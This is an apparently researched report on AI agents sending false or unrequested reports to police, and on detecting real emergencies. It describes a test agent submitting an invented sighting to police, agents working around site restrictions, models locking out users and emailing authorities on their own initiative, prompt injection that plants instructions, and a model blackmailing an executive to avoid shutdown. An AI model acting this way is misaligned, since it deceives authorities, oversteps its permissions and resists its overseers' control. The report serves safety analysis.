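Anthropic said Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, but added that further analysis might change its view. The explanation is plausible, since the model's job was to invent examples. Either way, the police received a first-person account of a sighting that was not marked as an example.

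### Why the tip reached no detective

The department's system marked the notification email as spam, and nobody forwarded the tip to the Real-Time Crime Center, which vets such information. The tip did enter the department's tip records for the case. Police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but no person had reviewed the tip, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The spam filter seems to have kept it from reaching a reviewer.

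Officials did not explain why the filter caught the tip. The blank contact fields may have contributed, but a frightened witness might leave them blank too. A filter that discards anonymous tips would protect detectives from careless AI agents, but it would also discard some tips from real witnesses, and nobody would count the cases missed as a result.

The tip named nobody and described nothing, so if a detective had read it, it would probably have wasted only a little time. A more capable model could have invented a car, a time and a physical description, and a detective might then have spent days investigating them or questioned an innocent person.

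Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and reached lower-risk tasks such as this one last. Police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

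A delay of weeks did little harm when the tip was about an old murder. But officers could reach a house within minutes of a false report of a shooting, so a company that reads transcripts afterwards would find the report too late. Such reports have to be checked before the agent submits them.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company then cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company has also built tools to block such actions, begun moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and said it is modifying its training.

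Cutting off web access is the surest of these measures, since a model without a connection can't reach a police website. But it protects the public only from Anthropic's own tests. Customers will keep giving agents web access because that is what makes them useful.

In Anthropic's tests, the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a reasonable minimum, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and future cases may differ. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for credible third-party verification.

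The training changes may also not address the Philadelphia failure. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In Philadelphia, the model met no obstacle. It had permission to use forms and found one that worked, so training it to stop at obstacles won't necessarily teach it to check who will read what it submits.

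In one test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step, but several times the model submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, none of which the department processed. An agent that wrongly assumes there will be a later check will be careless at the step that submits the form. A web form may give no sign that the next click is final, whereas a person dialling 911 hears somebody answer.

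The Philadelphia case shows that an agent can send police a false report that nobody asked for, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require the number of pages the agents visited, and ideally the number that had a form addressed to police.

### Tests in which models report their employers

Haiku 4.5 was apparently not trying to report a crime. In separate research, models found evidence of wrongdoing while doing office work and chose to report it to the authorities. These tests are simulations, with made-up companies and email tools that do not send anything.

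The behaviour became widely known in May 2025 through Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reported safety tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers gave Opus 4 access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or mass-emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it worked for a fictional drug company, found signs of falsified clinical trial data and wrote to US regulators.

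Anthropic wrote that earlier models had also done this, but less readily. It warned that such reports could be mistaken if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, and advised customers to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said at the time that the behaviour appeared only with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

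Outsiders soon tested whether that was true and whether other companies' models did the same. Theo Browne, a software developer, built SnitchBench, in which a model processes the files of a fictional healthcare company that is hiding the dangers of a drug. Browne told each model either to act boldly on its values or simply to do its job, gave it either email alone or email and a command line, and counted how often it wrote to the government or the press. Simon Willison, another developer, recreated the test on a small scale and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reported the company as readily as Claude did. Browne later said that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest reporting rate of any model he had tried.

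In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues (2025) wrote a varied set of misconduct scenarios and tested models from several developers on them, because a single scenario can't show whether a model tends to report misconduct in general or is reacting to one vivid story. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Telling the agent to act morally raised the rates substantially, while a more complex task lowered them. Rates also fell when the researchers gave the agent more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, so that it had obvious alternatives to writing to a regulator.

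The last result is the most useful for anyone deploying an agent. A model that has alarming evidence and only an email tool can either write to somebody or do nothing. A form for raising concerns inside the company gives it a third choice, and a mistaken report made that way takes up a colleague's time instead of starting an investigation. The form is much less useful when the danger is immediate or when the managers who read it are the wrongdoers.

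### Willingness to report is not accuracy

These experiments mostly measured how often a model reports. They provide much less evidence about whether it reports the right things, because the scenarios usually contained flagrant wrongdoing. For example, a model that reported every company it worked for would have received the top score on SnitchBench.

Some evidence on how accurately AI models report misconduct comes from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source tool that uses one AI model to play out scenarios with another. Anthropic included cases of supposed misconduct that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy or releasing clean water into the ocean. Models sometimes tried to report these too. Anthropic suggested that they were responding more to elements of a whistleblowing story, such as secret memos and complicit bosses, than to actual harm.

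Even a low rate of such mistakes would produce many false reports if agents were widely used. Suppose agents work through a million sets of company files, ten of which contain evidence of a serious crime. If the agents report eight of those ten and wrongly report one in 1,000 of the others, police would receive about 1,000 false reports and eight real ones, so about 0.8% of the reports would be correct.

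In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how it wants the model to behave. In it, the company asks Claude to almost entirely rule out reporting people to outside parties without authorisation. The company's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. It also asks Claude always to be willing to refer users to emergency services when life is at risk. The user then decides whether to call, which prevents many false alarms but fails if the user is unconscious.

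The guidance doesn't show how well current models follow it. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations that summer on models from six developers, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, to look for serious misbehaviour by agents. The simulations covered both harmful requests that a model obeys and harmful actions that it takes on its own initiative. An unrequested email to police might belong in the second group, but a general measure of misbehaviour doesn't show how often models contact authorities. The 2025 rates describe models that developers have since replaced several times, so they aren't reliable estimates for agents on sale today.

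### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can also get an agent to contact police through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The agent's model receives both the user's request and this material as text, so it may follow the planted instructions as though they came from the user. Developers train models to distinguish the user's instructions from planted ones, but the training does not always work.

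Prompt injection could in principle make an agent raise a false alarm. The agent would need to read the attacker's material, have a tool that can contact police, and follow the attacker's instructions. Many agents already meet the first two conditions, since any agent that can browse the web and submit forms can reach a police tip page, as Haiku 4.5 did by accident.

The available attack success rates are for harmful actions other than contacting authorities. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested an agent that works in a user's browser on 123 test cases. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. These figures come from the company that sells the agent, but they suggest rapid progress.

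Public attackers may be more inventive than a company's own testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. A low success rate per attempt protects a user from a stranger who tries once, but much less from a stalker who can send a new message every day.

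Tricking a model into making a false emergency report might be harder than inducing the actions in these tests, because a model may be more cautious about contacting police. It might also be easier, because developers want models to respond to people who need help, whereas an instruction to send somebody's passwords to a stranger looks suspicious. Only a test with a mock police form or emergency line could settle this. The test would also need to include real pleas for help, since otherwise an agent that ignored every plea would appear perfectly secure.

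An attacker might be able to cause a false report by giving an agent convincing false evidence, without planting any instructions. In SnitchBench and the Opus 4 tests, researchers wrote fake documents, and models treated them as real and emailed the authorities. Every one of those emails would have been a false report if the tools had been connected to anything. A filter that looks for hidden commands would find none in this kind of evidence.

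This resembles the hoaxes that reached police through crisis hotlines, in which honest staff passed on a lie. An agent's report might be even harder to trace, because police would see the account of the agent's owner rather than that of the person who wrote the planted text. The agent's logs could help if they record which document each claim came from.

### Invention, misjudgement and deception

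The incidents and tests contain three different failures, and a safeguard that stops one may do nothing about another.

| Failure | Example | Most relevant safeguard | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents facts | The sighting in Philadelphia | Block any report whose claims do not match something the agent observed | True facts that the agent misreads; lies in its sources |
| The agent misjudges true facts | Reporting a company for putting sugar in candy | Send concerns to a person who knows the setting | Wrongdoing by that person; emergencies that can't wait |
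| Someone deceives the agent | Fabricated files or planted instructions | Require confirmation from a source the deceiver does not control | A deceiver who controls both sources |

In Philadelphia, a program that compared the tip with the agent's log would have found a web page but no sighting. This comparison is fairly simple because everything the agent experiences is recorded as text and images. It would not help in the candy case, where every statement in the report could be correct and the error is in treating sugar as wrongdoing. It also would not stop an agent that had been deceived by a document, because the agent's false claims would match what it read.

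Limiting an agent's tools works against all three failures. An agent that sorts a company's invoices doesn't need a tool that can contact police, and removing it has almost no downside. Limiting tools is harder when the agent's job includes summoning help, such as when it watches over an older person at home. Developers of these agents could at least separate the part of the system that reads emails and web pages from the part that can place a call, and pass only a few fixed facts between them. Human confirmation could also help with each failure, but only if the person approving the report can see more than the agent's summary.

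The failures can also combine. If an agent wrongly calls for an ambulance and then invents answers to the call-taker's scripted questions, a small misjudgement becomes a detailed, urgent false report. Training agents to answer "I don't know" would make their calls less persuasive, which is useful when the call is a mistake.

### How far simulations predict real behaviour

Models often recognise when they are being tested, and some then behave differently. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A simulation that looks artificial could therefore badly understate what an agent would do at work.

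The same problem affected tests of Haiku 4.5, the model in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic decided not to publish its full results from scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often remarked that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour.

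By contrast, a more recent OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that agents responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real use. This was true of all six models studied. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

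So the direction of the error depends on what the model infers the tester wants. An agent that treats a whistleblowing scenario as a test of courage may report more often than it would in a real office, while one that treats it as a test of restraint may report less often.

An audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the rate at which a model contacts authorities in tests up or down.

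Simulations are good for comparisons but much weaker for forecasting how many false reports police will receive. If adding an internal reporting channel halves the number of emails to regulators in one set of scenarios, it will probably reduce them in real use too, even if the simulated rates with and without the channel differ from the real ones.

Tests are also limited by what their designers think to include. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as checking whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. Researchers testing whether models report to authorities chose inputs full of fraud and moral pressure. But the false report that reached police came from a routine web-form exercise, which Anthropic had ranked among its lower-risk tests. A better set of inputs would include many dull tasks in which the model could come across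 a police form, run on copies of real websites that don't transmit anything, along with a few emergencies in which contacting someone is right.

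## Experiments on judging whether an emergency is real

An AI system, a company reviewer or a call-taker has to judge whether the danger is real before any of them can respond well. Researchers have tested how well software and people make that judgement, and how people use software's advice. Most of the tests report sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that a detector flags, and specificity, which is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag.

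### Software that reads messages

Verily, a health technology company, built a filter that uses a language model to spot mental health crises and threats of violence. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the filter on 1,800 messages written by language models, half of which showed a crisis. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. It also identified 99.2% of the messages involving violence towards others, and wrongly applied that label to about 0.5% of the rest.

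These scores are excellent, but the test was easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless half were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, so the filter seldom had to tell a threat from a dark joke or the plot of a thriller. When the team tried 794 messages from a dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia, sensitivity hardly changed, at 98.2%, but the share of harmless messages that set off an alarm rose from 0.8% to 14.1% (a specificity of 85.9%).

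The results for OpenAI's general moderation model differed even more between the two sets. It flagged only one of Verily's 900 harmless messages but missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because OpenAI did not build it to look for neglect or psychosis. On the Nvidia set, it caught 88.2% of the crises and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless messages. A company therefore can't assume that a detector's error rate on a test set will be the same among its own users.

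An audit of real conversations avoids some of this problem. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged it if at least three readings found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians who couldn't see those results then reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six real cases. The language model had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Its specificity was 99.2%, the same as the Verily filter's on its own test, but only six of its 11 alerts (54.5%) were correct.

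With six real cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The 1% base rate comes from an app that people use to talk about their mental health. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained a real case, as might happen with a general chatbot, about 11% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

Ash also has a separate safety classifier that checks conversations as they happen. In a wider audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that this classifier had missed, although the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had set up a private code in which black meant thinking intensely about suicide and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in symbols and colours, the classifier did not flag the conversation.

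Other detectors miss distress that a person never states. Transluce, an AI oversight lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, but most would still help with a farewell note or suicide-themed fiction when the user's distress should have been apparent. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a similar failure in a smaller test, where a user mentioned wondering about death without having a plan, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

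These misses now have legal consequences because nearly a dozen US states require companion chatbots to detect suicidal content and connect users to crisis resources. Several of those laws call for "evidence-based methods", but Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside strict medical settings.

There is less evidence about violent intent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compared a language model's labels for users' violent thoughts with human readers' labels on 20 messages. The model flagged all eight messages that most readers labelled violent, but also two of the 12 others. Those 12 are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

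### Why balanced tests flatter a detector

*Real Time Child Abduction And Detection System* (Yashwanth, Royal and colleagues, 2025) presents a camera system in which AI models describe a scene, discuss whether it looks like a kidnapping, and send alerts by phone. The researchers tested it by playing recorded videos in front of the camera. The system detected nine of ten staged kidnappings and wrongly flagged two of 20 ordinary scenes, one of rough behaviour between siblings and one of an adult helping a lost child.

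In the test, nine of the 11 alerts were correct, or 82%. That figure depends on the researchers' choice to make a third of the scenes kidnappings. Bayes' rule shows what happens at other base rates:

odds of a real case after an alert = odds before it × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so an alert multiplies the odds of a kidnapping by nine.

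| Share of scenes that are kidnappings | Share of alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 3, as in the test | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

Even the last row assumes far more kidnappings than a real street would have. At that rate, a camera that recorded 1,000 scenes a day would capture a kidnapping every ten days. It would also send about 100 false alerts a day. The 10% false-alarm rate is very uncertain, since two errors in 20 scenes are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 32%.

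The same calculation shows how much the Verily filter's drop in specificity matters. Its likelihood ratio was about 124 on its own test set but 7 on the Nvidia set. Verily's test set was balanced, and 99% of the filter's alerts there were correct. Nelson and colleagues estimated that if one message in 200 were a crisis, that share would fall to 38% with the error rates from Verily's set and 3.4% with those from Nvidia's. They concluded that, because of false alarms, even the best filters cannot be allowed to act without human review.

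### The record of suicide prediction

Psychiatrists faced this problem before chatbots existed. Hospitals have used questionnaires for decades to sort patients into high and low risk of suicide, with poor results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that machine learning on health records did no better, though researchers had hoped it would.

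In cohort studies, only 6% of the people the algorithms flagged for suicide later died by suicide, and 17% of those flagged for self-harm later needed hospital treatment for it. Specificity was about 95%, but the algorithms gave a low-risk label to more than half of the people who later died. The likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, close to that of the kidnapping detector. At a ratio of 10, about 0.1% of the people flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year, compared with 17% of those flagged after a hospital stay for self-harm.

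Two of the 53 studies show how the choice of sample can hide this. In an American study of 600 children seen in emergency departments, nearly half had harmed themselves, and 90% of the algorithm's warnings were correct. In a South Korean study of the general population, about 0.1% of people died by suicide, and 0.3% of the warnings were correct. The American algorithm was better at telling the groups apart, but at the Korean base rate only about 1% of its warnings would have been correct.

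A single accuracy score can be misleading. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* tested three models that classified 95% to 96% of teenagers correctly. The models caught only about a third of those who attempted suicide, and roughly three-quarters of their warnings were wrong. The reported rates imply that about 2.7% of the teenagers had made an attempt, so a program that labeled everyone safe would have been about 97% accurate.

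These results don't apply directly to software that reads conversations, because a message from someone who has just swallowed pills is much stronger evidence than a diagnosis in a health record. They are more relevant when a company reports a person for seeming generally dangerous, as OpenAI's revised criteria allow. The company is then making a forecast, and emergency responders need one for the next few hours. Base rates are lower over shorter periods. Spittal and colleagues cite a 6.5% risk of self-harm in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, but 2.1% in the first four weeks.

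Clinicians face the same limits. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) cite an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also note that a person can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation, so a correct assessment may be out of date by the time responders arrive.

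### Alarming words and people in danger

Researchers usually score a detector by whether it agrees with clinicians who read the same text. A detector can agree with them every time and still flag mostly people who need no emergency response. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a mental health chatbot, and measured both its agreement with clinicians and whether the people it flagged needed an emergency response.

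In its first benchmark test, Sona's classifier, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, flagged all 58 conversations in which experts saw current, active suicidal thoughts and only two of 309 harmless ones, a specificity of 99.4%. But the harmless group excluded all borderline conversations, where most errors would probably occur. A conversation can be borderline because of timing, since a person describing a suicide attempt ten years ago may use much the same words as a person planning one tonight. Mental health professionals therefore labeled both the type of crisis and when it took place in *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a related collection of social media posts.

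Glasner and colleagues then followed 1,274 adults who used the chatbot, which produced 365 alerts. A questionnaire item about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm triggered 315, and the conversation classifier triggered the other 50. Clinicians tried to reach each person and assessed 75. Only one said they were thinking of killing themselves at that moment. The clinician contacted a county crisis service, which arranged a welfare check with police. The person denied suicidal intent to the officers and did not go to hospital.

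That person's alert came from the questionnaire. The clinicians also completed 21 assessments after conversation alerts, and the person reported no current suicidal thoughts in any of them. The classifier may still have classified all of those conversations correctly, because many people have suicidal thoughts without being about to act on them. Such a person may well want a call from a counsellor, but a police visit could make things worse.

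More than half of the people who triggered alerts were never reached by the clinicians, and they may have been in greater danger than those who answered. Even among people like those assessed, the share in immediate danger could be as high as 7%. The low figure for immediate danger is a strong argument against sending police after every alert, but it gives little assurance about someone who doesn't pick up the phone.

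### The right warning with the wrong number

A chatbot can recognise an emergency and still give the wrong number for help. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health support, in a study published in August 2025. They sent each one a series of messages that began with feeling very depressed and ended with being about to take a bottle of pills. None responded adequately, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country.

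In Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the phone numbers the apps gave were American. Even after the researchers stated their location, only just over half of the apps gave the right number. Newer models may do better, but the cause of the errors is likely to remain, because a chatbot does not automatically receive the user's location.

A chatbot could ask one short question to find out which country the user is in before offering any number. A person who gets a foreign number may notice that it doesn't work and look for another, but if a company contacts responders itself, the user has no chance to correct a wrong location. Developers should therefore test how well a system locates users separately from how well it detects emergencies. A system that recognises 90% of emergencies but finds the right address for only 80% of those would get help to 72% of the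 people who need it.

### Judging a caller by ear

Call-takers can listen for signs of a false alarm that software can't get from text, such as a strange voice or an unconvincing story, but experiments suggest that both are weak evidence. In 2023, Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, in English or Mandarin. The listeners recognised the synthetic clips 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only a little.

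Cloned voices, which imitate a particular person, are harder to recognise as synthetic. In a 2025 study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. They judged the other 42% of clones and 38% of real voices to be synthetic, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so a listener's impression that a voice is synthetic would hardly change the odds that it is. Generic synthetic voices were easier to spot, with 41% judged to be human.

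A cloned voice could also fool someone who knows the victim. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that people judged a cloned voice and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. A relative who calls to check may need to ask a question that only the real person could answer.

The volunteers in these experiments knew that some voices would be synthetic, and they could not question the speaker. A call-taker can interrupt and ask for details, but usually has no reason to think about fakes, and a phone line removes some of the sound that might reveal one. An emergency communications centre could measure the combined effect of these differences by adding synthetic callers to its training exercises without telling staff which calls were synthetic.

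In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 reports of lie-detection experiments and found that people told lies from truth with an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. People correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, and police officers and other professionals did no better than students. Most of the liars had little at stake, so a hoaxer describing a murder might be easier or harder to catch. Still, CISA's advice to ask for checkable facts, such as the caller's full name and location, looks sounder than relying on whether the caller seems honest.

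### The Copenhagen trial

Software might help call-takers by analysing calls as they happen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this at the medical emergency centre in Copenhagen, where dispatchers question callers and send ambulances. The software transcribed each call and updated the estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second.

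Between September 2018 and December 2019, whenever the estimate passed a set threshold, a program randomly showed or hid an alert on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. The researchers later used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to identify which patients had actually had a cardiac arrest, and compared the calls for those patients with and without a displayed alert.

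| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was small enough to be due to chance. But the software was clearly better at finding cardiac arrests, catching 85.0% of them across all 169,049 calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It also raised more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions.

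Blomberg and colleagues mainly blame dispatchers for not acting on the alerts, and write that they should have provided more training. Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests that the software had flagged on their screens. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher who heard that a patient was breathing could not find out which words had led the software to predict an arrest.

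There was also little room for improvement. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so obeying every alert would have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten. It could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three points, which would matter to the patients concerned.

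Blomberg and colleagues estimate that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which may be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes. The same ratio would be much harder to justify if each false alarm brought armed police.

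The comparison excluded calls in which nobody had a cardiac arrest, so it doesn't show whether false alerts led dispatchers to send crews they wouldn't otherwise have sent.

### Ignoring alerts and trusting them too much

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, or too many false ones. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues interrupted people's work on a demanding computer task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were real. A person who answers a quarter of the alarms because a quarter are real will miss most of the real ones, unless something else shows which alarms are real.

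This may help to explain the Copenhagen result, but the trial did not test it, because the researchers did not vary how often the alerts were wrong. Dispatchers saw about five alerts a day across the whole centre, so low accuracy is a better explanation for any distrust than the number of alerts. Reviewers at an AI company could face both frequent and inaccurate alerts if they spend all day dismissing harmless conversations.

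The opposite error is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's judgement too readily. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who each classified 50 breast X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the X-rays with a correct suggestion but only 20% of those with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

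A reviewer deciding whether a stranger's messages are a threat has less to go on than the radiologists, who had the whole X-ray and years of training in reading it. Experience partly protected the radiologists, but it will help reviewers much less unless police share their findings with them.

Changing the threshold for sending cases to a human reviewer can trade one problem for the other. If software sends only the cases it scores highest, most will be real, and the reviewer may start approving them without much thought. A hoax written to be as alarming as possible would be among them. If the software sends everything faintly suspicious, the reviewer may start dismissing cases just as automatically. Airports check for this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. An AI company could similarly add invented threats and convincing hoaxes to its reviewers'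 queue, as long as it removed them before anyone called the police.

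## Field results for verification, tiers and human confirmation

Burglar alarms offer the longest record of people checking a machine's request for police. Monitoring companies usually phone the building first, and contact the police if nobody answers or the person who answers can't give the right code. Even after that check, 94% to 99% of the alarms police respond to are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020).

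The phone call is a weak check because nobody answers in an empty building, whether a burglar or an insect set off the sensor. Blackstone and colleagues cite a British study in which insects triggered 30% of alarms and pets 10%. Alarms account for 10% to 20% of calls to American police, and a typical response takes two officers 20 minutes. In a study of California cities, 16,000 responses led to eight arrests.

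When many alarms are false, police give alarm calls low priority. In Salt Lake City, officers used to take 40 minutes on average to reach one. Most burglars would have left by then, so the false alarms had made real ones much less useful.

### Verified response in Salt Lake City

Verified response is a rule that police attend an alarm only after a second source confirms it. Salt Lake City introduced it on 1 December 2000. A private guard now drives to the building, usually for $35, and calls the police if there are signs of a break-in. Officers then treat the call as top priority. The figures below come from Blackstone and colleagues. Response times are in minutes and seconds, measured from dispatch to arrival.

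| Year | Police responses to alarms | Real alarms among them | Response time, top-priority calls | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 | 9:02 | 2,244 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 | 12:04 | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 | 11:12 | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 | 5:32 | 2,512 |
| 2005 | 577 | 5 | 4:10 | 2,172 |
| 2014 | 420 | 4 | 4:42 | 1,691 |

Alarm responses fell by 90% in the first year, and the reduction lasted. It is less certain how much this sped up other police work. The table shows response times to top-priority calls falling by more than half between 2000 and 2002, but Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* puts the improvement at "nearly one minute". That figure matches the change from 2000 to 2001, when nearly all the reduction in alarm responses occurred. Blackstone and colleagues suggest that response times fell further the next year because the department had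 needed time to adjust its planning. Wider motorways or a change in how the department recorded times could also explain the later drop, so one minute is the safer estimate.

The effect on burglary is uncertain too. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of cities that had no such rule, chosen to resemble it before 2000. They estimated that the rule was associated with 26% fewer burglaries, but they do not claim that it caused the difference. The number of burglaries actually rose by 16% in the first two years before it dropped. SecurityInfoWatch's *Column*, an opinion piece against the rule, notes that property crimes rose from 15,530 in 2000 to 15,859 in 2005 while they were falling nationally. That is a rise of 2%, and property crime includes many thefts that no burglar alarm would detect. The evidence gives little support to the fear that the rule would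 attract burglars to the city, but it is too weak to show that the rule prevented burglaries.

The table also shows that police attended between 23 and 97 real alarms a year from 1998 to 2000, and no more than ten a year afterwards. The department may have started logging a guard's report as a burglary in progress instead of an alarm. If it didn't, some real break-ins may have gone without a police response.

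Verification probably made police respond faster to burglaries that guards confirmed. Private guards typically arrive in 6 to 15 minutes, and by 2008 police took about 13 minutes to respond to a top-priority call, including the time on the phone. The total was therefore 19 to 28 minutes, compared with 40 before verification. Sending a guard first saved time only because police had been so slow. An ambulance normally leaves at once for someone in cardiac arrest, who could die if it waited even six minutes for a guard to confirm the emergency.

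Police still respond to panic, robbery and duress alarms without waiting for a guard to verify them, because a person under threat may not be able to wait. According to the department, 99% of these alarms are also false, even though a person has to press the button. Verified response would not stop someone from bringing police to a building by pressing a panic button or phoning in a false report. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* suggests answering panic alarms only if they come from a building. If police applied that rule to smartwatches, they would avoid false calls from ski slopes but also ignore a wearer under attack in a park.

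### Why later adopters got different results

Blackstone and colleagues also obtained counts from seven other cities with the rule. The last column compares the year before the rule with the second year after it or, for Dallas, the first year after it.

| City | Year adopted | False alarms in the year before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | 2004 | 16,343 | −97% |
| Burien, Washington | 2004 | 1,041 | −89% |
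| Dallas, Texas | 2006 | 57,307 | −45% |
| Breckenridge, Colorado | 2004 | 738 | −24% |
| Lakewood, Colorado | 2004 | 7,111 | −16% |
| Aurora, Colorado | 2004 | 14,311 | −8% |
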